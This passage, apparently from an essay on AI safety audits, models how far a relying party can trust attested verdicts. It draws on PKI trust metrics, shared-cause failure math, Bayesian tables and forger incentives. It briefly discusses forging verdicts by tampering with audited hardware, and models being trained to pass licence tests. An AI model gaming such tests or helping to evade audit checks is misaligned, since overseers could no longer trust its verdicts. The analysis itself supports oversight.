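The chance that something in the chain has failed is about 14%, almost three times the figure for one root, so any unnecessary link is worth removing. A regulator who collects the auditor's key in person removes the certificate authority from the chain and lowers the chance of failure to about 10%.

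Forgery is less likely to succeed when two roots support the same claim and the reader requires them to agree. Suppose the auditor runs the test on Intel and AMD machines, and a forger has a 5% chance of being able to fake each report. If the two chances are independent, the forger can fake both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. A reader who accepts either report alone gives the forger two chances, which raises the risk to almost 10%.

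One root can replace another only if both vouch for the same thing. Intel's signature on what ran can't replace the auditor's judgement of what the result means, so for most of a typical verdict, the relying party has to trust each root for its own part. The main exception is the claim about what ran, where an auditor who watched the test and a processor that attested to it can confirm each other's account.

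Cryptographers in the 1990s faced a similar problem in deciding how far to trust a stranger's public key. Maurer's *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* gives each of the user's assumptions a probability and computes the chance that enough of them hold for the user to derive the conclusion. In one example, a single path of certificates gives a confidence of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. A second, separate path raises this to 0.8076, but if both paths then run through the same additional certifier, the figure falls to 0.537. Running an audit on two makers' processors adds similarly little if one careless auditor signs both results.

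### Shared causes

Two roots rarely fail independently. Engineers who assess systems with backup equipment, such as nuclear plants, often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each component's failures have a cause that disables the backup too. If each component fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With *p* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.2, the result is 0.01 + 0.0016 = 0.0116. That is more than four times the figure for independent roots, and most of it comes from shared failures.

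Adding a third maker would only lower the chance of joint failure to 0.0101 if the shared cause disables all three. Halving *β* would lower it to 0.0070 with just two makers, so a relying party should generally look for less similar roots before adding another.

A *β* of 0.2 is probably too optimistic for Intel and AMD machines in the audited company's own building, since one interposer design might defeat both. An Intel machine and an auditor who watched the test share fewer weaknesses, although a bug in the test program could still make both report a wrong result.

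Shared causes can also be hard to see. PGP, an email-encryption program, by default accepted a key once two partly trusted keys had signed it. Reiter and Stubblebine, in *Method for providing authentication assurance in a key-binding system*, found that Jeffrey Schiller had signed the key of PGP's author, Philip Zimmermann, with two different keys. They know of no foolproof way to automate deciding whether two keys are independent, since one person can use several names and close friends can act together. A program that counted the cloud operator and the verifier in Google's pilot as two independent witnesses would make the same mistake.

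Second-hand opinions cause a similar problem. *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains*, a set of slides by Audun Jøsang, describes a user who sees four people vouch for a key but doesn't know that all four relied on a fifth person. Jøsang recommends passing on only first-hand evidence. If an insurer, a cloud marketplace and two large customers have all accepted a model because of one audit, another reader still has only one audit as evidence.

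### How much a pass should change the reader's mind

Suppose a relying party starts out 70% confident that a model is safe, and a safe model would pass the test 95% of the time. Let *f* be the chance that an unsafe model would still arrive with a valid-looking pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is safe after a pass is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × *f*)

| Chance that an unsafe model gets a pass (*f*) | Chance that the model is safe | Remaining chance that it is unsafe |
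|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 18.4% |

The last column is a better guide than confidence, because confidence falls only from 0.99 to 0.92 between the first and third rows, while the risk of relying on an unsafe model rises ninefold.

Splitting *f* into its two sources shows what better roots would add. Let *r* be the chance that the maker of an unsafe model could and would obtain a false verdict, and *t* the chance that an honest run of the test passes an unsafe model. Then *f* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*t*. The next table gives the chance that a model is unsafe after it passes.

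| Roots of trust | *t* = 0.02 | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to defeat (*r* = 0.5) | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.3% |
| One fairly good root (*r* = 0.05) | 3.0% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| Two roots with some shared causes (*r* = 0.0116) | 1.4% | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Perfect roots (*r* = 0) | 0.9% | 4.3% | 8.3% |

With a test that misses one unsafe model in five, adding a second root cuts the risk from 9.8% to 8.6%, and perfect roots would cut it only to 8.3%. Keeping the original root but using a test that misses one in 50 would cut the risk to 3.0%. A better test makes almost no difference, though, if the company can easily forge the verdict. Assurance money should therefore go towards reducing whichever of *r* and *t* is larger. For many current tests that is probably *t*, unless the audited company has the machine to itself.

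A relying party may not have much basis for any of these numbers. In *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains*, Jøsang deals with this by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which must add up to 1. The paper uses a well-known example of two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would put the chance of drawing red at one half for both urns, but the opinion is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the first and (0, 0, 1) for the second. An established certificate authority is more like the first urn, because it has a track record, and a new AI auditor is more like the second.

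When an opinion comes through an adviser, Jøsang multiplies the adviser's belief by the reader's trust in the adviser. Any distrust of the adviser becomes uncertainty about the claim. For example, if a reader's opinion of an auditor is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and the auditor's opinion that the model is safe is (0.9, 0, 0.1), the reader's opinion that the model is safe is (0.72, 0, 0.28).

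This is a sensible way to treat a March attestation report after somebody breaks that type of processor in September. The relying party's confidence should go back towards the original 70%, not to zero, because a forgeable report is no evidence that the model is unsafe. Proof that the company forged the report would be evidence of that, since the company presumably had a reason to forge it.

Reiter and Stubblebine object that Maurer never properly explains where the probabilities should come from. Maurer suggests, for example, that a key confirmed by recognising someone's voice on the phone should get at most 0.95, and they see no connection between that number and any random experiment. The same objection applies to every number in the tables above. The best answer is to use ranges, which Maurer also suggests, and see whether the decision changes. If a buyer would make the same choice with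 *r* at 0.01 and at 0.2, the buyer doesn't need to settle which is right.

### Who could forge the verdict, and whether it would pay

Fixed probabilities suit accidents better than fraud, because a forger looks for the weakest point. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) instead count how many keys a forger must compromise before readers accept a false one. They prove that no rule can protect readers once the forger controls every certifier of some widely accepted key. The best rules resist almost any attack that compromises fewer keys, but a simplified version of Maurer's rule can fail when a forger compromises a single key.

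Levien and Aiken also distinguish between stealing a certifier's key and the easier attack of tricking the certifier into vouching for someone untrustworthy. An AI company can likewise mislead its auditor without stealing the auditor's key.

Counting what a forger would need works well for safety verdicts. If the auditor publishes the test's hash and leaves the enclave to report the score, a forger needs only one attestation key. If the auditor also watches the run and signs the score, the forger has to enlist or deceive the auditor. If the auditor signs whatever the enclave reports without watching the run, the verdict has two signatures, but the forger again needs only one key.

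The next step is to ask who could do it and what they would gain. A forger who cares only about money will go ahead if

*G* > *C* + *qL*

where *G* is the gain, *C* the cost of the forgery, *q* the chance of exposure and *L* the loss if exposed. This resembles the condition for an honest auditor, with the cost of the attack added.

| Possible forger | How it could forge | Cost | Gain from a false pass | Main deterrent |
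|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company, on its own server | Attach an interposer, or tamper with an AMD hypervisor | Parts for under $1,000, plus skilled staff | An earlier launch, a licence or large contracts | A repeat of the test; a whistleblower |
| Cloud provider | Do the same to its own machines, or sign a false verification result | Low | Small, unless it owns or has invested in the AI company | Loss of its other customers |
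| Chip maker | Certify one extra key | Close to nothing | Close to nothing | Loss of every customer who relies on attestation |
| State | Order a company at home to help, or break into one abroad | Low at home, higher abroad | Possibly enormous | Exposure and its diplomatic cost |

The attack takes few resources for nearly everyone in a position to carry it out. The four differ in how much they would gain from it and how much they would lose if caught.

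Suppose a false pass would earn an AI company $20 million by bringing a launch forward. Forging it would cost $200,000, mostly in staff time, and exposure would cost $100 million. The forgery is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 19.8%. A chip maker that stood to gain $1 million and lose $10 billion would be better off staying honest if the chance of exposure were above just 0.01%. Most companies would not commit fraud even if it paid, but a relying party can judge a company's incentives much more easily than its managers' character.

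This comparison applies only to a forger with a reputation to lose. Rezabek and colleagues point out that participants in decentralised finance, where people trade through software without a bank, often have no stable identity that others can verify. A new company that owns one server and could close next month is in much the same position, so its promise to guard the server gives little assurance.

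Even a small customer is at risk, because the AI company can show the same false verdict to a thousand customers. The gain to compare with the cost of faking the verdict is therefore the total that all of them would pay.

A relying party can also ask how much money backs the signature. *Authentication Metric Analysis and Design* (Reiter and Stubblebine, 1999) proposes a metric in which each certificate states how much its signer will pay anyone it misleads. The metric gives the least that the user could recover, whichever signers turn out to be at fault. In a chain, this is the smallest amount that any signer promises. If an auditor promises $2 million, a certificate authority $100,000 and a chip maker nothing, the chain's insured value is zero. The relying party should therefore ask the auditor to cover the whole verdict, including the hardware. *Reasoning About Trust and Insurance in a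 Public Key Infrastructure* (Millen and Wright, 2000) extends insurance to other kinds of signed statements.

An insured amount is easier to use than a probability, and whoever promises to pay has a reason to investigate. But a payment can only make up for financial losses, and the worst failures of a safety test could kill people.

### Graded attestation results

A verifier can summarize an attestation report in more detail than a pass or a fail. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which the verifier separately grades up to eight aspects of a machine, including the hardware, the configuration, the programs in memory, and whether the machine's data came from attested sources. Each grade is a number in one of four tiers.

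| Tier | Standard values | Example for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 | 0: too little evidence for a conclusion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | 2: genuine and supported |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | 32: genuine, but with known vulnerabilities |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | 97: the verifier doesn't recognise hardware that it should |

If grades from several tiers fit, the verifier must choose one from the worst of those tiers. The relying party decides which aspects are mandatory and which can disqualify a machine. In the process Voit and colleagues suggest, the relying party accepts the machine only if every mandatory aspect is graded affirming and no disqualifying aspect is graded contraindicated.

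An Intel server that is vulnerable to TEE.fail should arguably get a 32 for its hardware. But Intel's tables can still rate such a machine "UpToDate", and a verifier that simply follows them would give it a 2, which is an affirming grade. Before trusting an affirming grade, a relying party should find out which known attacks the verifier takes into account.

The format has no grade for who has custody of the machine, which is a serious omission for audits. A verifier could partly make up for it with the grade for the machine's identity, by recognising only processors on a trusted custodian's list. The May 2026 version is still a draft and was due to expire on 19 November.

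Sokolov translates the tiers into plainer words for non-specialist reviewers. An affirming result becomes "attested", and a warning or contraindicated result that contradicts the reference values becomes "contested". Neither word clearly fits a machine that matches every reference value but has a known vulnerability, which a relying party would want to know about.

Voit and colleagues don't require the verifier to prove how it reached a grade, so the relying party also has to trust the verifier's software. TrustMee, the verifier that Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built, makes this a little easier. Its signed result includes a hash of the code that checked the evidence and, where available, the public key of whoever signed that code. A relying party can then reject results from code it doesn't recognize.

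A related proposal, *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), grades how easily outsiders could catch a false claim about a system. Level 1 requires only that the program file be public. Level 3 requires public source code, level 4 a reproducible build and level 5 a formal proof of the security properties. The whole system gets the level of its weakest part, so closed chip firmware would hold an otherwise open audit system below level 3 if the provider listed the firmware as a part. The provider grades itself first, then outside evaluators check the grades and choose their own weights. All five contributors work at Google, which would be among the companies grading themselves.

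### A customer choosing a model

The confidence a relying party needs depends on the stakes. In Maurer's example, a user accepts a confidence of 0.3 for a birthday invitation but wants far more for an important contract. If a model would bring a benefit *B* when safe and a loss *L* when unsafe, using it makes sense when the odds that it is safe are better than *L* to *B*.

A retailer that expects a chatbot to bring in $100,000, but could lose $1 million if the chatbot behaves badly, needs odds better than 10 to 1 that it is safe. With the same 70% starting confidence, *f* must be below about 0.22. One fairly good root and a test that misses one unsafe model in ten give an *f* of 0.145, so the retailer can go ahead.

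A hospital with the same possible benefit could lose $10 million. It needs odds of 100 to 1, and *f* must be below 0.022. The test alone misses 10% of unsafe models, so no combination of signatures would be enough. The hospital could look for a better test, but it might be cheaper to reduce the possible loss, for example by having a nurse read each answer before a patient does.

For most customers, the auditor deserves the most attention and the certificate authority the least. The chip maker's signature on the audit is useful, but few providers also attest the service that the customer will use.

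A customer can partly fill this gap without trusting any root. If the deployed model mishandles 5% of the customer's typical requests, a trial of 60 such requests has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The trial takes an afternoon and uses the customer's own prompts and tools. It is much less useful for detecting rare dangers or harms the customer wouldn't know how to recognise.

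### A regulator licensing a model

A regulator can change the chance of forgery as well as estimate it. It can decide who holds the machine, choose the auditor, and make the company keep the audited weights. In the example of the company that would gain $20 million, repeating one audit in four would make forgery unprofitable if a repeat always exposed a false verdict. With a fine that doubled the company's loss to $200 million, a 9.9% chance of exposure would be enough.

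The regulator needs these powers because a company that can't sell its model without a licence has more to gain from a false pass than one trying to impress a single customer. The regulator should first take the machine out of the company's control, then require signatures from organisations that each observed something firsthand. For example, a custodian could sign for the machine, a chip maker for the program, and an auditor for the test and what it means.

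Requiring a model to pass every check will also block some safe models. If three independent checks each wrongly reject a safe model 2% of the time, almost 6% of safe models will fail at least one. A company should be able to request a new test on another machine, as long as the regulator counts every attempt.

The test will also get worse once a licence depends on it, because companies will train their models to pass. *t* will then rise even though nobody forges anything. A regulator that spent its whole budget on secure hardware would miss this, so it should keep part of the budget for writing new questions and following up on models that passed and later caused harm.

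### Two rival states checking an agreement

Rival states start with less trust. Suppose one state thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other is keeping to an agreement on which models it may run, and that a state in compliance would pass an inspection 95% of the time. A pass raises the first state's confidence to only 45% if a state in breach could also pass half the time, but to 95% if a state in breach could pass only 2% of the time. Stronger roots make far more difference to rival states than to the retailer.

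The inspection may also miss less than a safety test does, because inspectors only have to establish whether a data centre ran an approved model, not whether that model is safe. If they can do this by repeating the computation, *t* may be small, in which case most of the remaining doubt is about forgery.

Adding more signatures from the same country does little to reduce that doubt. To the Chinese government, an order from Washington may be enough to make Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and an American auditor all fail together. If every failure has that shared cause (*β* = 1), the beta-factor formula gives a joint failure chance of *p*, however many American signatures there are. An American official could raise the same objection to several Chinese signatures.

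Each state therefore needs at least one root of its own in every check, such as its own computer cluster in Cankaya's guarded room.

If inspectors check 50 sites every month and 1% of checks fail because of a fault, they will see about six false alarms a year. Before the first failed check, the states should agree on how to investigate one, because a state that expects false accusations may prefer not to sign.

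### Questions to ask, in order

An unsatisfactory answer to any of the first three questions can end the inquiry before the relying party has spent anything on checking signatures.

1. What exactly did the auditor sign, and does it cover the intended use?
2. How large is the possible loss compared with the benefit? This ratio sets the highest acceptable *f*.
3. How often would the test pass an unsafe model if everybody were honest? If this is already above the limit, better signatures won't help.
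4. Who would gain from a false pass, counting every customer who will see it?
5. Who had custody of the machine, and who checked the attestation report? If either was the party in question 4, the hardware evidence is worth little more than that party's word.
6. Who chose and paid the auditor, and what did the auditor see first-hand?
7. How many separate organisations would the likeliest forger have to defeat, deceive or recruit? Two companies with the same owner count as one. If a government is the likely forger, so do all the companies it can give orders to.
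8. Which software verified the report, and which warnings did it accept?
9. Does the signing key really belong to the auditor? A call to a number from an independent source may be enough.
10. Is the tested model the one in service, with the same system prompt, tools and filters?
11. Has anybody withdrawn the verdict, a key or the processor's certificate, and who will check again next month?
12. Who will pay if the verdict is wrong, and how much?
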